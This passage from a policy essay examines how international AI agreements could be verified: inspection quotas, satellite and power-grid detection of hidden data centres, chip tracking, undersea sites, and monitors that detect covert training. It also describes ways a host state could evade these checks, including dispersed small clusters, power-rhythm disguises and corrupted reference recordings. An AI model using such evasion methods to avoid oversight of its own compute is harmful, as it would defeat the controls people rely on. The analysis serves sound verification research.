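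Practice inspections might preserve some deterrence in the meantime. Masterson proposes holding one every year to show that the OPCW is ready. When she wrote in 2021, the most recent one had been in Thailand in 2011. But the OPCW's readiness does not address the main doubt, which is whether any government will request a real inspection.

### Inspections that needed no accusation

Governments have been far more willing to use short-notice inspections when a treaty gave them a yearly allowance. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the United States and Russia carried out 328 in total before inspections stopped in March 2020, by the US State Department's count. The two quotas add up to 324 over nine full treaty years, so both countries used essentially their whole allowance every year.

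The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. The total was 185 for each side, not counting visits to check initial declarations and watch missiles being destroyed. Members of the CFE Treaty had carried out more than 4,000 inspections by the mid-2000s.

These quotas removed most of the obstacles that have discouraged challenge inspections. Sending an American team to a Russian missile base did not imply an accusation, because the United States was going to use all 18 of its visits anyway. If intelligence had prompted the choice of base, Washington did not have to say so, and no one was embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing wrong. A Russian inspection in return would not have stood out as retaliation, since Russia already had 18 visits of its own.

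The comparison is somewhat unfair to the challenge inspection, because the missile treaties sent inspectors to listed sites, where governments had less to fear from surprise visitors. But the Vienna Document applied yearly quotas to undeclared areas. Its inspectors could choose an area without alleging a violation there, although hosts could still close sensitive points to them. The challenge inspection therefore requires an accusation because negotiators designed it that way, not because visits to undeclared places must involve one.

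Quotas did not keep the inspections going when relations broke down. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in December 2007, in a dispute over NATO's refusal to ratify an updated version, and stopped admitting inspectors under it. It withdrew completely in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty. In early 2022, as its troops gathered near Ukraine, Russia refused Vienna Document inspections, citing the pandemic. The following year it stopped providing the yearly information about its forces that the arrangement depends on.

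The INF inspections ended in 2001, when the treaty's 13-year inspection period ran out. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it no longer had the right to inspect, and the old inspections would have covered only listed sites. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

New START's inspections stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own teams from reaching the United States on equal terms. It suspended participation in the treaty in February 2023. When New START expired three years later, neither country had inspected the other's nuclear forces for almost six years.

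## Can undeclared data centres be found?

A right to visit undeclared sites helps only a government that knows roughly where to send its inspectors. The biggest data centres are not hard to locate. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, one working site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips and supplies 237 megawatts (MW) to its computers. But a forbidden training run might need a much smaller site, which its owner would try to hide.

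### What satellites can see

Analysts look for AI data centres from above by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they also use building permits to find addresses, and compare images over time to see when workers cleared the land and put on the roofs. Analysts have plenty of time to do this, because the large sites that Epoch tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

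Epoch AI's catalogue, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites by August 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch had located when they wrote held only about 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking for the largest sites, so the figure understates what a determined search could find. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

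Thermal images can help show whether a building is in use. Chips run and need cooling day and night, so a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range while other buildings warm and cool. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, the monitoring company SynMax reports on its own drone survey, which showed a 50 MW building with cooling units installed across the roof. All the units were cold, so the building was not yet operating. Neither kind of image shows what the computers are for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and that even telling data centres from other industrial buildings may be difficult.

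### The 10,000-chip estimate

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most unconcealed sites of 10 MW (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site fits into roughly 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller clusters use cooling equipment that is also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

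The table shows how long a cluster of each size would need for a large training run if its chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Towers or large chiller plants | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Towers or large chiller plants | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 9.5 months | 8 years |
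| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 8 years | 79 years |

The direct evidence for the estimate comes from one image classifier, which the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that they are relying on a single analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable size, because more effort or secret intelligence methods might find smaller sites. Four sites are also a very small sample, and a test on known data centres does not measure how many innocent factories the classifier would flag across a whole country.

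Concealment can allow larger data centres to go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to hide.

The Omaha site has about 20 times the computing power of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, so a secret copy of a leading data centre would be conspicuous. A secret site just below that detection limit could still cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Satellites therefore protect an agreement with a high threshold much better than one with a low threshold.

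Satellite detection will become less effective as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect a data centre's cooling rather than its computing. At Omaha, 10 MW now runs about 8,400 H100-equivalents. On Epoch's projection, the same power would run nearly 23,000 in late 2028.

### Following the electricity

Power records can reveal sites that look ordinary from above. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a cluster of only 16 H100 chips, with its cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A training cluster also draws power around the clock, so its load factor (average load divided by peak load) is close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

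A utility can also compare the power leaving a substation with the total on its customers' meters. Any gap beyond normal losses suggests an unmetered load. BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, Canada, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity at an estimated 4,000 sites. Each site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent, which is good evidence that the method works when the utility wants to find the culprits. But in an international dispute, the suspected state might control the utility and could falsify its records. Parshall assumes that domestic data is trustworthy and leaves out sites that generate their own power.

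An evader could also place a cluster inside a larger business and share its electricity meter. Parshall assumes that the cluster would go unnoticed if the business used at least five times as much power, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips this way.

### Splitting up the cluster

Hiding a cluster of 16 chips is useful only if many such clusters can train one model together. Normally, chips in a training run exchange updates constantly, which is why developers put them in one building. Newer methods let each cluster train its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with the others over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates this approach with clusters of at most 16 H100-equivalents. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 34 clusters and $31 million of hardware, while a run of 10^26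 FLOP would take 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion. Because training on so many small clusters is inefficient, the larger run would produce a model only as good as one trained in a single place with about a fifth of the computation.

Using a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assuming a connection ten times faster, Parshall estimates that a 10^26 FLOP run would need only about 130 clusters. The gap between 130 and 4,706 shows how uncertain these figures are. The largest published run of this type reached 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one two-hundredth of 10^26. Both studies assume that the evader has two years because an agreement has slowed AI progress. Rahman calculates that, at the present pace, newer chips and methods would overtake any run longer than about four and a half months. An evader would need roughly five times as many chips to finish within that time.

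Dispersal also gives inspectors more chances to find a hidden cluster. If 130 clusters were hidden among the 235,000 possible sites, fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would give a 95 per cent chance of entering at least one of them within two years. A run of 10^25 needs only 13 clusters, and the same chance of finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise the chips. If they did so half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

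America's workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a domestic inspectorate could manage these numbers. Foreign inspectors could not if their quota resembled the 18 visits a year allowed under New START. The other state would then have to trust the host's own inspectors. Even after a successful visit, as Rahman notes, a regulator might be unable to prove that one small cluster belonged to a larger run.

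### Chips, suppliers and insiders

Investigators can search chip records instead of looking for buildings. A registry would record each chip's movement from the factory to a declared site, and investigators could follow up on any that disappeared. Records for chips already in use are incomplete. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a specific company, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

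A million missing chips would fill 100 sites at the estimated detection limit, or five the size of the Omaha site. No one could have hidden more than that, and most of the missing chips may be in ordinary use at small companies. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

Chips could help to report their own location. In one proposal that Rahman describes, a server at a known place sends a chip an encrypted question and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply after t seconds means that the chip is no further away than

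distance = speed of light × t / 2

A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the sender. That might show which country the chip is in, but not which building. The operator could also disconnect it, although it would be suspicious if many chips stopped replying at once.

Customs records can show a surge of chip imports that declared data centres don't explain, and banks can flag unusually large purchases. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could avoid these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Domestic production matters most for an agreement between the United States and China. American companies design many of the chips and Chinese companies make some of their own, so each government would depend partly on the other's records.

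A data centre also needs chillers, generators, transformers and people to install them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using suppliers' documents to look for hidden sites, but puts more weight on insiders. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. In an invented example, if each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one did. With 30 carefully vetted people and a 0.1 per cent chance each, it would be 3 per cent. A state would therefore keep the group small, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

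| Signal | What it can reveal | Is the host's consent needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling, substations, heat | No |
| Drones and aircraft | Finer detail of the same features | Yes, to enter its airspace |
| Power records | Large, steady or unmetered loads | Yes, unless spies obtain them |
| Chip sales and customs records | Chips missing from declared sites | Not for foreign sellers' records; yes for the host's own |
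| Construction suppliers | Unexplained orders for cooling and power equipment | Not for foreign suppliers |
| Insiders | Location and purpose of a site | No, but the host can watch or threaten them |

### A test case on the seabed

One possible hiding place is under the sea, where companies have already put computers in sealed capsules. Microsoft kept one with 864 servers off the Scottish islands of Orkney for two years, but it used only 240 kilowatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, using 150 to 200 megawatts. Its answers come from rough calculations, because nobody has built such a site or searched for one.

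Power and cooling for an undeclared data centre would be manageable, but maintenance would be much harder, because large clusters constantly need people to reconnect cables, clean optical fibres and replace parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A state could install spare equipment to work around failures, but at great expense and with long delays.

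Once the site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat. The study estimates the warming of the water from

temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

If a site 100 metres wide releases 200 MW of heat that mixes through 10 metres of water, a current of only 0.17 metres per second keeps the temperature rise to about 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In nearly still water the rise could be between 0.7 and 2.4°C, so a data centre would be hard to hide in a lake or sheltered bay.

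Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The microphones would usually have to be inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships and wind farms also make similar sounds. An underwater drone with sonar could identify the capsules, but an alert host would probably notice it.

An undersea data centre is easiest to detect during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the power cables needed. Satellites can track these ships and watch the shipyards, and maintenance would later bring ships back to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Vibration sensors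 can help with underground sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that they have to be close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

### What inspectors could check inside

Remote signals can lead a government to a building that uses a lot of steady power and has large chillers. The building could be an AI data centre, but it could also be a cold store, a cryptocurrency mine or a data centre with no AI chips. Inspectors who get inside can open the cabinets and see which it is.

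Inspectors at an undeclared site would start by counting the chips and recording their models, which gives the site's maximum computing speed. Wasil and colleagues propose that AI chips carry unique identifiers for inspectors to compare with declared inventories. An undeclared site has no such inventory, but inspectors could still use the serial numbers to find out who bought the chips and which sales records were false. They would not need to read every number. A site with 10,000 chips in servers of eight has 1,250 servers. If 5 per cent of those servers contained chips missing from the registry, a random sample of 60 servers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

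The power and cooling equipment provides a separate check. Inspectors can follow the cables from the substation to each room and add up the capacity of the transformers. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity should roughly match the power capacity. If the owner shows them 2 MW of office servers in a building equipped for 10 MW, they can ask what the other 8 MW is for. The owner may have planned to expand, which empty rooms would support but a locked room would not. At Tarmiya in Iraq, an oversized electricity supply revealed a uranium plant that workers had already stripped.

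Comparing the building with its plans could expose hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design during construction. At an undeclared site, inspectors would arrive after construction and get the plans from the host, so they would need to measure the rooms themselves and consult old satellite images. Such images revealed the hidden lower storey in North Korea.

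All these checks require inspectors to see the machines, but the chemical weapons rules would let a host shroud them. A host could also remove chips or falsify logs before the inspection. Even a full count of the chips would establish only what they could have computed, and inspectors would need other methods to find out what they were actually used for.

### What a host could move in five days

Workers would have to disconnect and load 12,500 servers, more than 100 an hour around the clock, to empty a site of 100,000 H100 chips in the roughly five days that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection timetable allows. Satellite images would probably show the trucks. The substation, cooling towers and heavy cables would stay behind, and the chips would be useless until the host had another building with the same equipment.

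A site of 10,000 chips has 1,250 servers, so clearing it within five days' notice would mean removing about ten an hour. Several teams could manage that, though they would still leave behind most of the power and cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container that one truck could take away, and a 16-chip cluster is only two servers. For clusters this small, five days' notice would make a visit almost pointless unless the host did not know that anyone suspected the site. Dispersed clusters are somewhat harder to move all together, because moving 130 of them at once would involve many people and interrupt the training, but a host that knew which one inspectors had chosen would need to move only that one.

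### How good the evidence would have to be

A right of entry is therefore essential only for a fairly narrow set of sites, those that outsiders have already picked out but cannot identify, probably with between about 1,000 and some tens of thousands of chips. Much larger sites are usually visible without a visit, and much smaller ones are too numerous and too easy to move. Baker and colleagues treat inspections of suspected sites as a supplement to insiders and chip records, partly because a well-hidden site might never attract suspicion. That is right for finding sites, but a photograph of the racks taken during an inspection might convince a third government that a particular warehouse held a forbidden cluster, which an informer's report or a gap in a chip registry rarely would.

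Inspectors would need evidence to narrow down which buildings to visit. If one illegal cluster were hidden among 1,000 similar buildings, 18 random visits would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding it. For an even chance, the evidence would have to narrow the list to 36 buildings, assuming inspectors always recognised the cluster when they visited it.

A formal accusation would need stronger evidence. If a clean result would harm the requesting state as much as proof would help it, the state should request an inspection only if inspectors are more likely than not to find proof. If inspectors would confirm a real cluster nine times out of ten, the state should be at least 56 per cent sure that the cluster exists. If the host could move enough equipment to cut that rate to five in ten, even certainty would not justify the request.

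If one building in 1,000 houses an undeclared data centre, inspectors would need evidence about 1,250 times as likely to appear at such a building as at any other to be 56 per cent sure they had found one. Three independent signals would be enough if each were 11 times as likely. Satellite images and power records may not be independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as if they were, because a cold store would look suspicious on both. Missing chips traced to the building's owner, or a report from someone who had worked there, would add much more.

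A yearly quota would lower the standard. If a clean result then did only a fifth as much harm as proof would do good, the same government could reasonably use one of its visits on a building it thought 19 per cent likely to contain the cluster.

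## Can a monitor tell when a cluster is training a model?

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips, but the chips keep almost no trace of what they computed last month, because each new job overwrites the memory. The host can move or delete the model weights that a finished training run leaves behind, and can edit the activity logs. A chemical weapons challenge inspection can last up to 84 hours, about 1 per cent of a year, and a host with a few days' notice could switch to permitted work before the inspection began.

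*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the problem as one of accounting. The host keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check it, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s supplies 876 million hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out one such run. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure falls to about 92 per cent.

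Occasional visits cannot come close to either figure, so proposals for declared clusters rely on sensors that record all year, much as American inspectors watched the gate at Votkinsk for 13 years. Sensors cannot monitor an undeclared cluster until somebody finds it.

### The rhythm of a training run

A declared cluster may spend much of its time on inference, running a finished model to answer users. Training looks different from outside because each adjustment of the weights repeats the same cycle, in which the chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results. The chips in a large cluster work in step, so the whole building's power demand rises and falls about once a second.

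Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a detector that looks for this rhythm on the building's power supply. A test for one fixed frequency fails because real runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links clog. They therefore adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a drifting tone. The program cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

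score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) / number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of how far one frequency stands out from the typical level in its frame. A rhythm whose frequency drifts slowly still scores well, because the path loses only one point for each small step in frequency. The uneven load of inference scores poorly, because no slowly changing path can follow its peaks. The team set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of five-minute records without a large training run would exceed it.

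These records came from a computer simulation because data centre owners do not share such measurements. The simulated training follows published data on chips and data centres, but the team built the inference part itself and has not checked it against real traces. The team's hardware tests used a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, mainly to measure how much some disguises slow training. That chip could not replace the simulation because its power draw changed by only about 0.4 per cent between parts of the training cycle.

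In the simulation, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of five-minute records when the host did not try to hide its training. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. The team also tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95 per cent of records in 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid 73 per cent of records, but in an experiment with a small model of 30 million weights, training with it took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. How much extra computation a leading model would need is unknown.

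### How the evidence builds up

A large training run lasts for weeks, which gives inspectors thousands of five-minute records to combine. In the method that Kimpson and colleagues tested, each record contributes a factor of

1 / (2√p)

where p is the share of training-free records that score at least as high. A record that only 1 per cent of training-free records would match contributes a factor of 5, while an ordinary one contributes less than 1. The program multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five records in a row at the 1 per cent level are enough.

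Against the most effective disguise, this test detected 44 per cent of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. For 25 of the 200, the evidence did not grow on average, so monitoring them for longer would not have helped.

The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. However, the product it calculates shrinks while nothing suspicious is happening, so inspectors would have to restart the calculation regularly to catch a run that began later. Restarting it daily at 100 data centres would produce about one false alarm a week.

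An inspectorate could cope with that, but real buildings would probably produce more alarms than the simulation. The detector responds to any steady cycle of about the right length. Offline inference in large batches may have such a cycle, and so may programs unrelated to AI. The A100's own power-management system produced a rhythm within the detector's search range. Permitted training would also trigger the detector, and the score does not measure the size of a run. That is a serious problem for the US-China agreement that Daley imagines, which would allow undeclared runs below the threshold.

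### Sensors on individual chips

Measurements on a single chip contain more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

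In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters built into Nvidia chips, which report quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. On nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips, their program identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. The host controls the software that these readings pass through, so it could forge them. The result would hold against a host trying to deceive the monitor only if chips had tamper-resistant counters and a secure way to report their readings, which nobody has yet built.

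Both programs learned from labelled examples of training, and both did worse against some disguises missing from those examples. Detection of the hardest one fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it ranged from 48 to 88 per cent until they added a second check, which raised it to at least 98 per cent. An inspectorate using such a program would need to keep anticipating new disguises.

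Kimpson (2026) avoided this problem in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by training the monitor only on permitted work. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The monitor compares each five-second stretch of current with recordings of that work, and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches look unusual.

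On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training inside declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began; for the rest, the median delay before detection was 3.0 seconds. In separate tests of five kinds of disguise, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to this monitor, as a determined host might, and he left out the disguise that had caused the earlier programs the most trouble.

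The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. It ran declared inference for only 28.5 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during those minutes, but the test was so short that the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour.

### When the reference recording is wrong

Inspectors would have to make the reference recordings on the host's own chips while the host controlled the software. Kimpson tested what happens when such recordings are incomplete or false. When he left idling out of the reference, the monitor sounded the alarm 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A monitor that does this is useless, but inspectors would notice the problem at once.

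Other errors caused no alarm. Some reference recordings define normal work, and others set the alarm threshold. If either kind included training, the monitor treated later training as normal. Adding a minute and a half of training to about half an hour of threshold recordings completely hid one type of later training. An honest mistake could be just as damaging. When the threshold recordings included idling but the other recordings did not, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm throughout the declared work.

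The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a host is complying. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves and checking that it raises an alarm. This test would have exposed the honest mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. But the monitor in the threshold recordings would have passed, because it still caught ordinary training and missed only the minute and a half of hidden training.

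Kimpson concludes that inspectors must be present when the reference recordings are made, and that the recordings must be made over several sessions. In a rough check, a reference made from a few minutes of a single run wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. He likens the problem to warhead verification, where inspectors may compare each weapon with a reference item but must first establish that the item is a real warhead. The American trial FT-34 showed that watching a host's technicians at work rarely exposes tampering. Witnesses in a data centre would do no better unless they also controlled which programs ran.

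A legal duty to admit inspectors does not solve this, because a host could admit them on time and still spoil the monitor during one recording session. The host would also have to cooperate repeatedly, because every new type of declared work needs its own recordings. A cloud company whose customers change their programs each week might need inspectors almost permanently. The detector for a building's power supply has a similar weakness if inspectors set its threshold from periods that the host says were free of training. They could instead set it using artificial comparison records generated from the readings themselves.

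### How much computation a power meter can miss

To apply a compute threshold, inspectors need to know the amount of computation as well as its type. Energy seems a natural measure, because every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from this balance:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

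The meter measures only total energy use. On an A100, an operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the data. The same declared job could therefore use twice as much energy in one run as in another, and the meter reading cannot show whether the extra energy went to the declared job or to undeclared work.

The team built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, with undeclared work in only one of each pair. The undeclared work reached 41 per cent of what the chip could have done in that time. The calculated upper limit is 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 because undeclared work may use a faster number format. That limit overstates the danger because it assumes the operations that use the least energy, which only multiply zeros and do not train a model.

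The limit would fall to 34 per cent if inspectors could rerun the declared work and measure its energy use themselves, and to 5.9 per cent if they could also assume that the hidden work resembled ordinary language-model computation and that the chip stayed warm and loaded throughout. But rerunning the work helps only if inspectors know what clock speed the host's chip ran at, and no method for establishing that is ready to use.

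The team did not extend its formula from one chip to a whole data centre. If the 5.9 per cent figure applied to 100,000 H100s, about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year could go unaccounted for, nearly twice a threshold of 10^26. A power meter can therefore help check a large cluster's reported computation but cannot verify it on its own.

### Checking the declared work

The power calculations assume that the declared work took place, which inspectors would have to check separately. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway, not yet tested on real hardware, that would let them do this by recording hashes of all traffic entering or leaving the cluster. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the host kept the data. The host could monitor the line to the inspectors to check that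 it carried nothing else.

Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the host would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would confirm that the data produced those hashes, then repeat the declared computation to see if it gave the recorded output. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

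With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that falsified one record in 1,000. If the host falsified one in 10,000, the chance would be 27 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of records falsified, not the amount of traffic, so a bigger data centre does not need a bigger sample.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so a host could blame a suspicious mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results when the chip model, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together all stayed the same. The only exceptions were some programs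 for compressed models. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduced the results of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need the host's type of chip.

The host would have to hand over all those details, including one extra number per step for how many requests the chip handled together. The secure facility would also need the model weights and the users' requests, which are among a company's most sensitive data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

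Cankaya tested inference only. For training, the host could save the weights at intervals and log which data it used, so that inspectors could rerun the training between two saves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of check as still needing research.

Rerunning records can show that a declaration is true but not that it is complete. The gateway makes it harder to leave traffic off the record, but a host could still train a model inside the cluster and keep it there. Sending the model out over the network would be harder, but the host might still manage it. By the gateway paper's worst-case estimate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte-sized model in less than three days if reruns tolerated small differences in output. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage.

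### What each method asks of the host

| Method | What the host must allow or supply | What an alarm or mismatch would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter for the building | A meter on the supply cables, safe from tampering | A steady cycle like that of training |
| Current sensors on chips | Physical access to the machines and supervised recordings of every type of declared work | Work unlike the declaration |
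| Counters built into chips | Tamper-resistant chips and software | Activity that resembles training |
| Network gateway | Control of every outside link, and storage of all the traffic | Data that does not match its hash |
| Rerunning declared work | Weights, inputs, software and settings, in a facility that both sides trust | A false declaration |

A host that agrees to the power meter gives up little more once it is installed. Inspectors can learn more from the methods lower in the table, but most of those depend on the host supplying honest information every week. A host could frustrate inspectors without refusing a visit by supplying records late, declaring its work vaguely or reporting a series of equipment failures. An agreement would have to specify how many such lapses amount to a breach.

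### From a few chips to a whole data centre

The measurements on real hardware cover at most eight chips at once, and the results for a whole building are simulated. Some evidence suggests that larger systems are easier to monitor. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, because the traffic between chips added to the pattern. A training run on thousands of chips should also set off many sensors at once, which would distinguish it from scattered errors.

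But more sensors also produce more false alarms. At Kimpson's rate of one every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than 1,100 an hour if the errors were independent. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for groups of them, and nobody has measured how well that works.

It may be easier to limit a cluster's ability to train models than to detect training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours limiting the speed of connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The slow connections could carry enough text for inference but not the far larger exchanges of data that training normally needs. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not to the host's programs. Newer training methods that exchange data less often would make the limit less effective. A host that was allowed to train large declared models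 would also not accept the limit on the clusters it used to train them.

An alarm alone would often be too weak to support an accusation. Suppose one data centre in 1,000 is hiding a training run on a given day, and the power detector catches 87 per cent of such runs and wrongly flags 0.15 per cent of innocent data centres. A flagged site would then have about a 37 per cent chance of hiding a run. If a further 1 per cent of innocent sites ran harmless equipment with a similar power rhythm, the chance would drop to 7 per cent. In the earlier example of a suspected undeclared site, a government needed to be 56 per cent sure before making a formal accusation, and 19 per cent sure before using one of its yearly visits.

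Inspectors would also find less at a declared data centre than at an undeclared site, where the chips themselves would be the violation. The chips at a declared data centre are legal, and the suspicious program may have stopped before inspectors arrive. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a breach. His monitor gave the same alarm for training, for undeclared work unrelated to AI, and for a test in which the chip carried out the steps of training but discarded every change to the model.

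The sensible next step is to ask the host what the chips were doing and rerun the computation from the records it provides. An honest host can usually resolve the question this way without letting anyone into the building. If the records are missing or do not reproduce the output, that specific discrepancy is much better grounds for a visit than an unusual reading. The agreement could make the visit automatic, so that no government has to make an accusation.

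It would also need a rule for sensors that stop reporting, because the missing record may be impossible to recover, as it was in Iran. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three days, so a three-day gap in the readings could hide the whole run.

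## What an inspector can establish about model weights

A finished training run leaves a file of model weights. If the United States and China agreed to keep the weights of declared models in named places, an inspector at one of those places would want to confirm four claims:

- the file is the model that the host declared;
- the host's service runs that model;
- the host protects the file adequately;
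- no other copy exists.

Even an honest host that opens its entire site to inspectors cannot prove that no other copy of the file exists, though it can prove the claim about the file itself in minutes.

### Confirming the file

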